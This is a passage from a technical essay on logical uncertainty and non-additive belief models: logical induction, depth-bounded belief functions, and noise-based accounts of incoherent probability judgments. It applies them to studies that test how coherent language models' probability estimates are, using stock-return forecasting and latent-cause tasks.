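The additive guess and the description-dependent credences use the same numbers. N is a product of two four-digit primes only if the smaller is 1009, since no other four-digit prime is below 1,011, and the chance of that is about 0.001. "Composite" and "a product of two four-digit primes" are both provable truths about N, so a theory that attaches credence to events must treat them as one event with one credence. Yet the reasoner can sensibly give 0.41 to the first description and 0.001 to the second. These credences respect the one relation the reasoner can see,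 that a product of two four-digit primes is composite.

The two models differ in how they treat connections the reasoner has already noticed. Before the reasoner works out that 101³ is too large, it might reasonably give 0.41 to "composite" and 0.35 to "a product of exactly two primes", leaving 0.06 for products of three or more. Once it has worked this out, an additive guess must give both statements the same credence, while a description-dependent theory can still let the credences differ.

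### Weaker axioms

I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950, and the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. Ordinary coherence requires that a statement is never more probable than what it entails. As Garrabrant and colleagues describe this approach, the reasoner has to follow that rule only after it has proved the entailment. For example, if arithmetic proves that a number N is composite, then "1 + 1 = 2" entails that N is composite. Until the reasoner finds a proof, it may be more confident that 1 + 1 = 2 than that N is composite.

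A model can weaken additivity so that it applies only to statements the reasoner knows to be mutually exclusive. For example, Fermat's little theorem implies that if n is a prime above 2, dividing $2^{n-1}$ by n leaves a remainder of 1. So for a number N of about a million, "N is prime" and "dividing $2^{N-1}$ by N does not leave a remainder of 1" cannot both be true. A reasoner that doesn't know the theorem may give 0.59 to the first statement and almost 1 to the second, since only one of about a million possible remainders is 1. The weaker rule allows these credences, which sum to about 1.59, but the reasoner has to revise them on learning the theorem. About twenty squarings will then show that the remainder is not 1, which proves that N is composite without finding a factor.

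The weaker axioms permit a credence of 0.59 in "prime", but they also permit 0.05 or 0.99. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the axioms don't determine how to choose a credence before the reasoner has a proof.

Haim Gaifman suggested in 2004 that coherence should apply only within a small set of sentences. The three statements about the factors of N form such a set, and the reasoner's credences in them are coherent. If the set also included Fermat's theorem and the statement about the remainder, the reasoner's credences would be incoherent, so whether the reasoner counts as coherent depends on which sentences are in the set.

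A computable reasoner must give up either additive probabilities over all of arithmetic or certainty in every theorem. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can calculate an additive probability that gives 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a program existed, a computer could use it to go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, adding either the sentence or its negation to a list and always keeping the probability of the whole list above zero. At least one of the two choices would always keep it above zero, and the program would eventually confirm this by calculating precisely enough. The computer would then be generating a consistent theory that settles every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

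By Lopez-Wild's standard, therefore, nobody has to be fully coherent about arithmetic. The standard does not excuse incoherence about the factors of N, however, because any computer can factor N given enough time. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) note in *Inductive Coherence* that time is the usual obstacle with computations. A coherent distribution gives probability 1 to the output of every program that eventually stops, however slow, so it cannot represent uncertainty about that output.

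### Keeping additivity by allowing impossible states

List's method for Orwell and Blair, which keeps credences additive by including impossible states, also works for mathematics. Philosophers call such states impossible worlds, and the table of factors already includes them. Only the state in which the smaller factor lies between 503 and 1009 is consistent with arithmetic, but the reasoner treats all three states as possible. Its credences are additive, and it updates them by ordinary conditioning. A failed division counts as evidence, just as a voltage reading does for the broken device.

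*On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) describes human mathematicians in similar terms. On its account, a mathematician holds connected statements with varying confidence and checks special cases to decide what to believe about a conjecture. Proving a consequence of the conjecture raises confidence in it, and disproving one lowers it. Checking a case adds no information about the numbers themselves, whose properties were never in doubt, but it reduces uncertainty about the conjecture.

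Deciding which impossible states to allow is difficult. If any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences counts as a state, then "N is prime" and "N is not prime" can both be true, and every set of credences fits some probability distribution, so additivity rules out none of them.

Mercier and colleagues mention impossible worlds as a direction for future research, and suggest a middle course in which a reasoner that has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, should be certain of B. This rule avoids omniscience only if it is limited to steps the reasoner has taken. If it covered every step of logic, a reasoner certain of the axioms would have to be certain of every theorem, because a proof is a chain of such steps.

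*Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (2020) starts from a theorem prover with limited resources, which can refute some false sentences but not all. The paper uses this prover to construct an additive probability distribution over sentences. Logically equivalent sentences can get different probabilities, so the probability of a claim can depend on how it is described.

Impossible states may also help an agent reason about its own choices. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that knows its own program and can take either 5 dollars or 10. If it can prove that it will take the 10, it gives "I take the 5" a probability of 0. Calculating the expected value of taking the 5 then requires dividing 0 by 0, so the agent can't compare its options. An agent that reasons by proof alone can do worse and take the 5, because if "I take the 10" is false, it implies anything, including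 "I get nothing". Giving the impossible choice some probability would make the comparison possible but would not ensure a sensible answer.

### Depth-bounded belief functions

Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, start with non-additive beliefs that become additive as the reasoner thinks further. They introduce the idea with a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? More than 80 per cent of people get this wrong, mostly by answering that nobody can tell. The answer is yes, and finding it takes a single split into cases. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her.

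In their theory, a reasoner can always take simple steps, such as inferring T from "S or T" and "not S". Splitting into cases is harder, and the depth k is the number of rounds of splitting the reasoner can manage. At each split, the reasoner divides a case's mass between a statement and its negation. The belief in S at depth k is the total mass of the cases from which S follows by simple steps.

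To apply this to N, the reasoner starts with a single case of mass 1. In it, exactly one of three things is true: N is prime, its smaller factor is between 101 and 499, or its smaller factor is between 503 and 1009. "Composite" means that one of the last two is true. The reasoner first splits on "N is prime", putting 0.59 on yes and 0.41 on no. In the "no" case, "composite" follows by a simple step, but neither range of factors does. A second split, on "the smaller factor is between 101 and 499", divides the 0.41 into 0.29 and 0.12.

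| Statement | Belief at depth 0 | Belief at depth 1 | Belief at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Composite | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Smaller factor between 101 and 499 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Smaller factor between 503 and 1009 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| N is prime or N is not prime | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At depth 1, "composite" has a belief of 0.41 although its two parts have 0 each. At depth 2, all the beliefs are additive. The bottom row shows how far the theory departs from ordinary belief functions, which assign every logical truth a belief of 1 from the start.

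Baldi and Hosni prove that splitting can produce any additive probability over n basic statements by depth n, and that beliefs become additive in the limit if the reasoner's splits eventually settle every sentence. Checking whether such beliefs can meet a list of constraints takes polynomial time at any fixed depth, with some restrictions on the allowed splits. But the polynomial grows steeply with depth. With 100 candidate statements to split on, Baldi and Hosni's bound on the number of splitting patterns is 100 at depth 1, a million at depth 2 and $10^{14}$ at depth 3.

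Logic alone does not supply the 0.59, so the masses must come from another source. In Ellsberg's urn, the reasoner begins with a belief of 1/3 in red, 2/3 in "blue or yellow", and 0 in blue and in yellow. One split allows it to give 1/3 to each colour by symmetry, but any other division of the 2/3 would also be allowed. The split adds no information about the urn, so the non-additivity at depth 0 represents a question the reasoner has not yet considered, whereas in Dempster-Shafer theory it represents missing evidence.

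A more serious limitation is that the theory excludes cases with contradictions that simple steps do not reveal. In the example, nothing in the reasoner's short list of statements contradicts "N is prime", so the reasoner would keep its 0.59 however many splits it made. If the list included the rules of multiplication, "N is prime" would contain such a contradiction, and the definitions would exclude it. Baldi and Hosni note that the mass on such a case would have to move to the consistent ones, but they leave this step out to keep the definitions simple.

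### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction is the most developed theory of credences in unproved statements. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues had earlier sought an algorithm that assigns such credences within a limited running time (*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, 2015). As a minimum test, the algorithm should learn to give a credence of about 0.30 to statements that some enormous number begins with the digit 1, because about 30% of them are true. Logical induction derives this ability and many others from one condition about betting, in four steps.

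1. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
2. Each day the reasoner sets one price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and will both buy and sell at that price. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.
3. Traders are programs that choose their trades for day n in time polynomial in n. They can use past and present prices, but their trades may not jump suddenly when a price changes slightly.
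4. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit for ever, while its possible gains grow without limit. On each day, "possible" covers every way of assigning truth values that fits the sentences proved so far.

A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 0.5 forever, a trader could exploit the reasoner by buying one share a day. The trader could never lose more than it spent before the proof appeared, and after that it would gain 0.5 every day.

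This condition is weaker than de Finetti's because it limits the bettor's computing time and allows finite losses. Suppose a share in "N is prime" costs 0.59 for a thousand days, and a trader sells one share each day. When the prover shows that N is composite, the trader has gained 590. The weaker condition allows this because the gain has a limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. The program lists all the traders, gives each a budget so that none can lose too much, and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader would gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the amount a trader buys or sells changes continuously with the price, so a trader that would buy at a low price and sell at a high one must do neither at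 some price in between. This works even for the sentence "my price today is below 0.5", which is true when its price is low and false when its price is high.

### What a logical inductor guarantees, and when

Each sentence's price converges, and the limits form an additive probability. The limit is 1 for theorems, 0 for refuted sentences, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute.

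A reasoner could achieve part of this by waiting for proofs. The more impressive theorems concern prices set before the proofs are found. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input n. For large n, the prices on day n of the three possible outputs for input n sum to nearly 1, even if the program would take centuries to finish. If no efficient trader can predict certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 for those digits.

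Primality is easier to predict than the digits of π, because a trader can test whether an n-digit number is prime in time polynomial in n. So if on each day n the reasoner must price the statement that a certain n-digit number is prime, that day's price will be close to 0 or 1 for large enough n. Prices that stayed at 0.59 would make sense only if the market's traders were too weak to run such a test.

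None of this constrains N on a particular day. If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to 0, it would still be a logical inductor. No program can calculate how long to wait before the price of a provable sentence is close to 1. If one could, a computer could decide whether any given sentence was provable by waiting that long and checking the price, and no computer can decide that.

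Mercier and colleagues sharply criticize probabilities that a program only approaches in the limit. The reasoner never knows how close it is, or whether the current figure is too high or too low, and for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". Logical induction improves on convergence alone, because its prices reflect patterns before the proofs are found. But the theorems about it also hold only after some unknown day. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call the algorithm impractical. It runs extremely slowly, and it does not choose which questions are worth thinking about.

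### Estimating and acting before a proof

*Math for AI safety* (2026) brings up logical induction in connection with programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. It either finds a proof in the time allowed or fails, whereas logical induction would give it a probability that the other program cooperates in the meantime. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related theory in 2023 for agents that choose repeatedly among options whose values they can't calculate in time. The theory requires an agent to keep testing efficient strategies that promise more than it expects to get, but not to have coherent credences in every sentence.

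In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu sought a method closer to the one that gave the estimate of 0.59. What they call a heuristic estimator takes a mathematical quantity and a list of informal arguments, and returns a best guess. It treats the parts of a problem as independent until an argument shows how they are related. The calculation for N relied on the same assumption, since it multiplied the chances of not being divisible by 2, 3, 5 and the other small primes. The three left open whether a good general algorithm of this kind exists.

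### Does a reasoner need more than one number?

A logical inductor assigns a single number to each sentence, without using a credal set or masses on sets of possibilities. It can still be uncertain about mathematics, learn by calculating, and avoid unlimited losses to efficient traders. Logical uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to adopt credal sets or belief functions.

However, the prices are not exactly additive on any given day. A sentence and its double negation can have different prices until some trader profits from the gap, so the prices depend at first on how a claim is written. They resemble additive credences with an error that disappears over time, along with this dependence on wording.

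The theory also assumes, without argument, that each sentence has a single price. Garrabrant and colleagues make the reasoner buy and sell at the same price, which rules out the empty strategy of giving every sentence the interval from 0 to 1 and never trading. Their result shows that single numbers are enough for a certain kind of good reasoning, but not that a reasoner with intervals would do worse.

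Defenders of intervals can add that a single number does not show how much thought went into it but, as with the evidence about a coin, the difference shows up in how far the credence is likely to move next. After trying divisors up to 100, the reasoner gives probability 0.29 to finding a factor by 500, which would lower its credence to 0, and 0.71 to finding none, which would raise its credence to 0.83. The probability-weighted average of these two credences is 0.59, and the distance between them shows how unsettled the estimate is.

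## Telling the belief models apart from a reasoner's answers

A logical inductor's prices look like additive credences plus an error. The same description might fit people and language models, and it is the strongest alternative to credal sets, belief functions and support theory. If random errors can turn additive credences into answers that don't add up, such answers are not evidence of non-additive beliefs.

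Random errors often do not cancel out over many answers, because a credence near 0 or 1 has more room to move toward 0.5 than away from it.

### An additive core read with noise

*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) describes a reasoner that judges how likely an event is by counting past cases in memory. Each case has a flag that is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The reasoner misreads each flag with probability d, and its estimate is the number of 1s it reads divided by the number of cases.

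Suppose the event happened in a fraction p of the cases. On average the reasoner reads a 1 in a share 1 − d of those cases, and wrongly reads a 1 in a share d of the others. Its expected answer is therefore

$$(1-d)p + d(1-p) = (1-2d)p + d.$$

This pulls every answer towards one half. With d at 0.1, a credence of 0 becomes 0.1, a credence of 1 becomes 0.9, and 0.5 stays where it is. Three consequences follow for events that exclude each other:

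- An event and its negation still sum to 1, since (1 − 2d)(p + 1 − p) + 2d = 1.
- Three labels that cover every case sum to (1 − 2d) + 3d = 1 + d.
- The answer for "B or C" contains one d, while the separate answers for B and C contain two, so the disjunction falls d short of the sum of its parts.

In general, the answers for n exclusive parts exceed the answer for the whole by (n − 1)d.

The language model that gave 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25 to the three causes of the broken device may therefore have additive credences of about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and a noise rate of 0.15. Noise also explains why the probabilities a reasoner gives to an event and its negation can sum to 1 while those it gives to a longer list of alternatives sum to more, which credal sets and belief functions cannot explain.

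Costello and Watts tested the idea with combinations of answers in which the noise should cancel. Probability theory requires

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0,$$

and with two plus signs and two minus signs, the d's cancel as well. They used estimates from 83 people of how likely various kinds of weather were on a random day in Ireland. In 49 per cent of cases, people rated "A and B" as more likely than A or than B alone, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. Yet the combination above averaged only 0.66 on a scale of 0 to 100. In a second experiment, four combinations that should leave one d over averaged between 23 and 27, and two that should leave 2d averaged 49 and 53. A noise rate of about 0.25 fits all six.

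In the second experiment, the combination above averaged −3.9, and another that should also be zero averaged 3.8, so only their joint average was close to zero. Costello and Watts later allowed extra noise for statements containing "and" or "or". This helps account for such deviations, but it also makes the theory easier to fit to any data.

### Shrinking towards one half on purpose

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derive the same average answers without any misreading. Their reasoner recalls or imagines N cases, finds the event in S of them, and answers

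$$\frac{S + \beta}{N + 2\beta}.$$

The number β works like that many imaginary cases in which the event happened, and as many in which it did not. With β at 1 this is Laplace's rule of succession. Someone who remembers a single throw at a coconut, which hit, puts the chance of a hit at 2/3 instead of 1. The average answer matches the noise formula exactly if

$$d = \frac{\beta}{N + 2\beta}.$$

When fitting people's answers, Zhu and colleagues keep β between 0 and 1, so d cannot exceed 1/3.

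The adjustment can make estimates from small samples more accurate. Zhu and colleagues add that a reasoner who draws new cases for each question could hardly be coherent even without it. But accuracy doesn't require the incoherence that the adjustment adds, which arises because the reasoner treats every question as a choice between two possibilities. With five remembered failures and β at 1, its answers for the three causes sum to 8/7. If it instead added one imaginary case for each cause, and so two for "not A", its answers would be coherent on average. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people use the cruder rule because real events seldom come with a clear list of possibilities.

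The two accounts differ on conditional probabilities. To judge how likely a frosty day is to be icy, Costello and Watts's reasoner has to read two flags, and can misread either. Zhu and colleagues' reasoner, the Bayesian Sampler, imagines only frosty days and estimates the probability of ice as it would any other probability. In an experiment with closely linked kinds of weather, the Bayesian Sampler best fit the average answers of 40 of 59 people.

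Neither account explains why unpacking an event changes the answer, because the short and long descriptions pick out the same cases in memory. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the examples in a question affect where the search through memory starts. If so, the underlying credences can be additive even though the sample drawn from memory depends on the description.

People's answers also sometimes violate additivity by more than noise can explain. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 553 Americans who judged, shortly before the 2020 election, how likely Trump and Biden were to win various pairs of states. The probabilities of the four possible results for a pair should sum to 1, but people's totals differed from 1 by 1.25 on average. The noise formula gives an expected total of 1 + 2d, where d is the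 noise rate, so the expected excess is only 1 even at a noise rate of 0.5, where the answers contain no information.

The election data come from work on a rival theory, the quantum sequential sampler, which Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments*. The model uses the mathematics of quantum theory, in which answering one question can change the state that determines the next answer. Imannezhad and colleagues report that the quantum model predicted people's answers better than the Bayesian Sampler.

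### Noise in language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, seem to have been the first to apply these accounts to language models. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 to judge probabilities for 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, and combined the answers as Costello and Watts had done. The combinations, which should equal zero under probability theory, were further from zero when more d terms remained after cancellation, as they are in people. Larger models gave combinations closer to zero.

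That pattern is weak evidence of an additive core, because a model that answered 0.5 to every question would also produce it. Zhu and Griffiths therefore put each question to the models five times. The answers varied most when their average was near one half, and least near 0 and 1. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this, since its answers have variance

$$\frac{N\,p(1-p)}{(N+2\beta)^2},$$

which is largest when p is one half. In Costello and Watts's original version, where the reasoner reads every flag in a memory of m cases, the variance is d(1 − d)/m whatever p is. But if the reasoner reads only a random sample of the flags, its answers also vary most near one half. Zhu and Griffiths conclude that the answers do not separate the two accounts. They favour the Bayesian Sampler on theoretical grounds, because one can describe next-word prediction as a kind of Bayesian inference.

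GPT-5's errors look less like noise. Imannezhad and colleagues gave it the election questions, and its totals for the four results differed from 1 by only 0.001, which implies a noise rate of about 0.0005. Yet 19 per cent of its answers for "A and B" were higher than its answer for A or its answer for B. Almost none were higher than both, although random errors large enough to cause so many fallacies should sometimes produce answers higher than both. The closeness of the totals to 1 is not entirely convincing evidence of low noise, however, because GPT-5 could see its last seven answers. The questions about single states came first, so it could have got Biden's chance in Ohio by subtracting Trump's from 100.

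### Four checks

The belief models predict different relationships between a reasoner's answers to related questions. In this table, exactly one of the labels A, B and C must apply.

| Model | A plus "not A" | A plus B plus C | "B or C" against B plus C | "B or C" against "not A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | equal | equal |
| Additive with noise d | 1 on average | 1 + d on average | lower by d on average | equal on average |
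| Lower probability | at most 1 | at most 1 | equal or higher | equal |
| Upper probability | at least 1 | at least 1 | equal or lower | equal |
| Belief function | at most 1 | at most 1 | equal or higher | equal |
| Support theory | 1 | at least 1 | equal or lower | equal or higher |

Belief functions are a special kind of lower probability, so these checks can't distinguish them from other lower probabilities. The noise model is the easiest of the non-trivial models to refute, because it requires the same d in two columns, while a credal set allows gaps of many sizes. The rows for lower and upper probabilities assume that the reasoner always reports the same bound. A reasoner that switched between bounds from question to question could produce almost any pattern.

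### Ten questions about each item

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran all four checks in September 2026. They tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, on 160 items with three possible labels each. In 100 of them, the system had to say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it had to say whether passages from a medical paper support answering a research question "yes", "no" or "maybe".

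Li and colleagues asked three questions about each of the three labels: whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. A tenth question asked which label was right. Every question defined all three labels and stated that exactly one applied. Coherent answers must therefore average 1/3 across the three labels and 2/3 across their negations, however hard the items are.

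For Qwen, they used both the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" and the probabilities the model wrote down. They did not ask for written answers about disjunctions.

| | A label | "Not" the label | Either of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any coherent system | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Jev | 0.380 | 0.674 | 0.624 |
| Additive with noise of 0.14 | 0.380 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.238 | 0.498 | 0.435 |
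| Qwen, written answers | 0.342 | 0.713 | not asked |

These averages give the following results on the four checks.

| | Label plus "not" | Three labels | Disjunction minus its parts | Disjunction minus "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.054 | 1.141 | −0.137 | −0.050 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.736 | 0.714 | −0.041 | −0.063 |
| Qwen, written answers | 1.054 | 1.03 | not asked | not asked |

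The fit in the first table and the later fits are new calculations from the averages published by Li and colleagues, who did not fit belief models to their data.

### Jev: noise, or upper probabilities?

Noise raises the average answer for a label from 1/3 to 1/3 + d/3, so Jev's average of 0.380 implies a d of 0.14. The formula then predicts 0.620 for the other two labels together, which is close to Jev's average of 0.624. This counts as only one success, because the excess of 0.141 over the three labels and the shortfall of 0.137 in the disjunction both follow from the same two averages.

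The noise model fails on "not", where it also predicts 0.620 but Jev's average was 0.674. It would need a negative error rate to produce an average above 2/3. Adding more noise for more complicated statements would make the fit worse, since noise lowers any credence above one half.

Upper probabilities match the signs on the first three checks, but they cannot explain why "not A" received 0.050 more than "B or C", which is the same event. Also, exactly two of the three disjunctions are true for any item, so their upper probabilities must sum to at least 2, but Jev's sum to 1.87.

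Lower probabilities and belief functions can't fit the answers, because those for the three labels sum to more than 1. Support theory allows that total, but not the lower answer that both Jev and Qwen gave when the question named the other two labels. The study is a weak test of whether unpacking raises a judgment, because every question had already named all three labels. Naming two of them again should have little effect, though it's harder to see why it would lower the answer.

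Averaging over all 160 items also hides a difference between the two kinds of material.

| Jev's average answer | A label | "Not" the label | Either of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sentences | 0.378 | 0.696 | 0.624 |
| Medical questions | 0.383 | 0.638 | 0.624 |

On the medical questions, additive credences with a noise rate of 0.12 come within about 0.01 of all three averages. On the pairs of sentences, the answers for labels and for "not" could be upper probabilities, but the answers for disjunctions still could not. The overall average of 0.674 for "not" describes neither set well.

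Noise also has difficulty explaining Jev's confident answers. With d at 0.14, every question's expected answer should lie between 0.14 and 0.86, but Jev sometimes answered 0.01 or 0.99. The noise rate would have to be smaller for questions Jev finds easy. Even then, symmetric noise would keep the expected answers for a label and its negation at a total of 1, whatever the rate. Jev's answers summed to 1.13 on average when its answer for the label was within 0.2 of one half, and to 1.01 when it was at least 0.4 away.

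Intervals that narrow as the evidence becomes clearer would produce this pattern, and so would a habit of leaning towards "yes" when unsure. A gap also has less room near 0 and 1, but Li and colleagues found that Jev's errors still shrank as its confidence rose on a scale that stretches both ends.

### What repeating a question can show

Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice, and the two answers differed by 0.012 on average. The researchers estimate that with this much variation, an otherwise coherent system's answers for a label and its negation would miss a total of 1 by 0.013. Jev's answers missed it by 0.064, and averaging the two rounds reduced the miss only to 0.063.

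This rules out the simplest kind of noise, errors that scatter evenly around coherent credences. It does not rule out the kind Costello and Watts describe, because the pull towards one half is present in every answer and averaging does not remove it. But the repeated answers do limit what that noise could be. If d is 0.14, then by Costello and Watts's variance formula the reasoner would need a memory of about 1,100 cases for its answers to vary so little.

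The Bayesian Sampler does worse. With β at most 1, a d of 0.14 means that the reasoner draws no more than about five cases, so its answers to an evenly balanced question would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, compared with roughly 0.01 for Jev. Matching that would take a β of around 230, which is hard to justify as a vague starting assumption.

Both calculations assume that the errors are new each time. A trained network may make the same error whenever it receives the same words, in which case only rewording the question would reveal the error. But an additive core with a fixed error for each wording makes the same predictions as description-dependent credence, unless someone can say in advance which wordings cause which errors.

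Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each kind of question. They mention an earlier audit of Jev in which an ordinary paraphrase changed the answers as much as negation did, so part of the gap between "not A" and "B or C" may be general sensitivity to phrasing. However, the two answers differed by 0.060 on average, with a net difference of 0.050 in favour of "not", so the gap nearly always went the same way, which random sensitivity alone would not explain.

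### Qwen: ignorance, or reluctance to say yes?

Qwen's token probabilities for a label and its negation sum to well below 1, which rules out symmetric noise, upper probabilities and support theory. They look like lower probabilities. A belief function that puts a mass of 0.25 on each of the three labels and the remaining 0.25 on all three together gives a belief of 0.25 in each label and 0.50 in each negation, close to Qwen's averages of 0.238 and 0.498.

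An additive core with a one-sided error gives the same average answers as the belief function for every event except the certain one. Suppose the core's credence is p, but a quarter of the time a "yes" comes out as a "no". The average answer is then 0.75p, which is also the belief function's value. These averages therefore do not distinguish ignorance about a quarter of the evidence, which the belief function represents, from a mere bias against saying "yes".

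Qwen's answers to the disjunctions count against both accounts. Each account predicts 0.50 for "either of the other two", but Qwen's average was 0.435. This is also below 0.477, the sum of its separate answers for the two labels, and no lower probability allows that. Individual answers varied a lot, with some below the sum and others above it. Averaged over all the disjunctions, the shortfalls came to about 0.10 and the excesses to 0.06, leaving a net shortfall of 0.041.

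Some of this may come from the readout. In 30 per cent of the disjunction questions, "yes" and "no" together had less than 0.8 of the next-token probability, so the researchers had to rescale the two probabilities. Removing those questions reduced the average miss for a label and the matching disjunction from 0.343 to 0.278, which is still large.

Whether two answers contradict each other can depend on how the numbers are interpreted. For the label "entailment", Qwen gave an average of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". It leaned towards "no" on both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Li and colleagues treat an answer near 0 as confidence that the label is wrong, which would mean that Qwen contradicts itself. If the answers were Dempster-Shafer beliefs, two low values would show only a lack of evidence either way.

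Qwen's written answers err in the other direction, with the probabilities of a label and its negation summing to 1.054. A credal set can't account for both sets of numbers by taking the token probabilities as its lower bounds and the written answers as its upper bounds. If "not A" has a lower probability of 0.498, then A has an upper probability of 0.502, but the average that Qwen wrote for a label was 0.342. At least part of the non-additivity must therefore come from how the researchers obtained the numbers.

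Qwen's written total of 1.054 is the same as Jev's, but the answers behind it are different. Seventy per cent of the numbers Qwen wrote were 0.05 or 0.95. Only 12 per cent of its pairs had totals more than 0.1 away from 1, compared with 19 per cent of Jev's, but Qwen's errors were much larger. Qwen leaned towards "yes" on both a statement and its negation in 47 pairs. Jev did so in 31, and most of Jev's excess over 1 came from small amounts spread over many uncertain answers.

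## How coherent the probabilities of current language models are

Other studies from 2026 suggest that the inconsistencies Li and colleagues found become much smaller in some strong models but do not disappear. Li and colleagues' own results leave this open, because Jev is a specialised product and Qwen3.8-27B is a fairly small model.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models to forecast stock returns. They chose 100 cases, each one stock on one day between August and December 2025, and showed the model the previous 60 daily returns without naming the stock. The next day's return could fall into any of four ranges, divided at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model answered each question in a fresh session, where it could not see its other answers. This resembles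 ordinary use, in which related questions may come from different people.

The arbitrage profit, which also measures how far the answers are from the nearest coherent set, averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Changing each answer by about 0.2 percentage points would typically make GPT-OSS-120B's answers coherent, while some of Mistral's would have to change by about 20 points.

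GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, was the most coherent of the 15 models, ahead of later ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It still allowed a profit of at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six. Rounding cannot explain these profits, because rounding answers to four decimal places creates a profit of at most 0.00005.

### Adding up over a hidden cause

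The stock questions state all the possibilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on a harder task, where the model has to infer something hidden from records and then take it into account. The test relies on a rule known as the law of total probability. An event's overall probability must equal the average of its probabilities in the different states of the hidden fact, weighted by how likely each state is:

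$$P(E) = \sum_h P(E \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Here E is the event and h stands for each state in turn.

In one item, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model is given a record of how often each source's past reports were right. Given these records, one newspaper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if that newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate call and compared its direct answer for the overall probability with the total implied by its other answers.

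Potash measures the gap between the two in log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). Near one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Near 0 or 1 the same gap is fewer points, so a move from 1 to 2 per cent is about as large on this scale as one from 33 to 50.

| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
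| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gap is less than two percentage points.

To separate noise from persistent inconsistency, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Gaps of 0.4, −0.4 and 0 for one item depend on the wording and average out, whereas a gap of 0.3 each time means the model's judgments conflict. Potash estimates the noise from the variation among the three gaps. Their average still contains some noise, whose expected square is one third of the squared noise for a single wording, so Potash subtracts that amount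 before calculating the persistent gap. For instance, GLM's noise of 0.53 would typically leave a three-wording average about 0.31 from zero even if the model were coherent.

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from unstable answers and would shrink if answers were averaged over several wordings, while Gemini's would persist. The statistical evidence for a persistent gap is clear only for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose gap is much smaller than the other three. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on 83 comparisons from 57 items, and the true figure for Opus could be as high as 0.14. DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its average gap because DeepSeek was nearly exact on most items but far off on a few, and squaring the gaps gives those few more weight.

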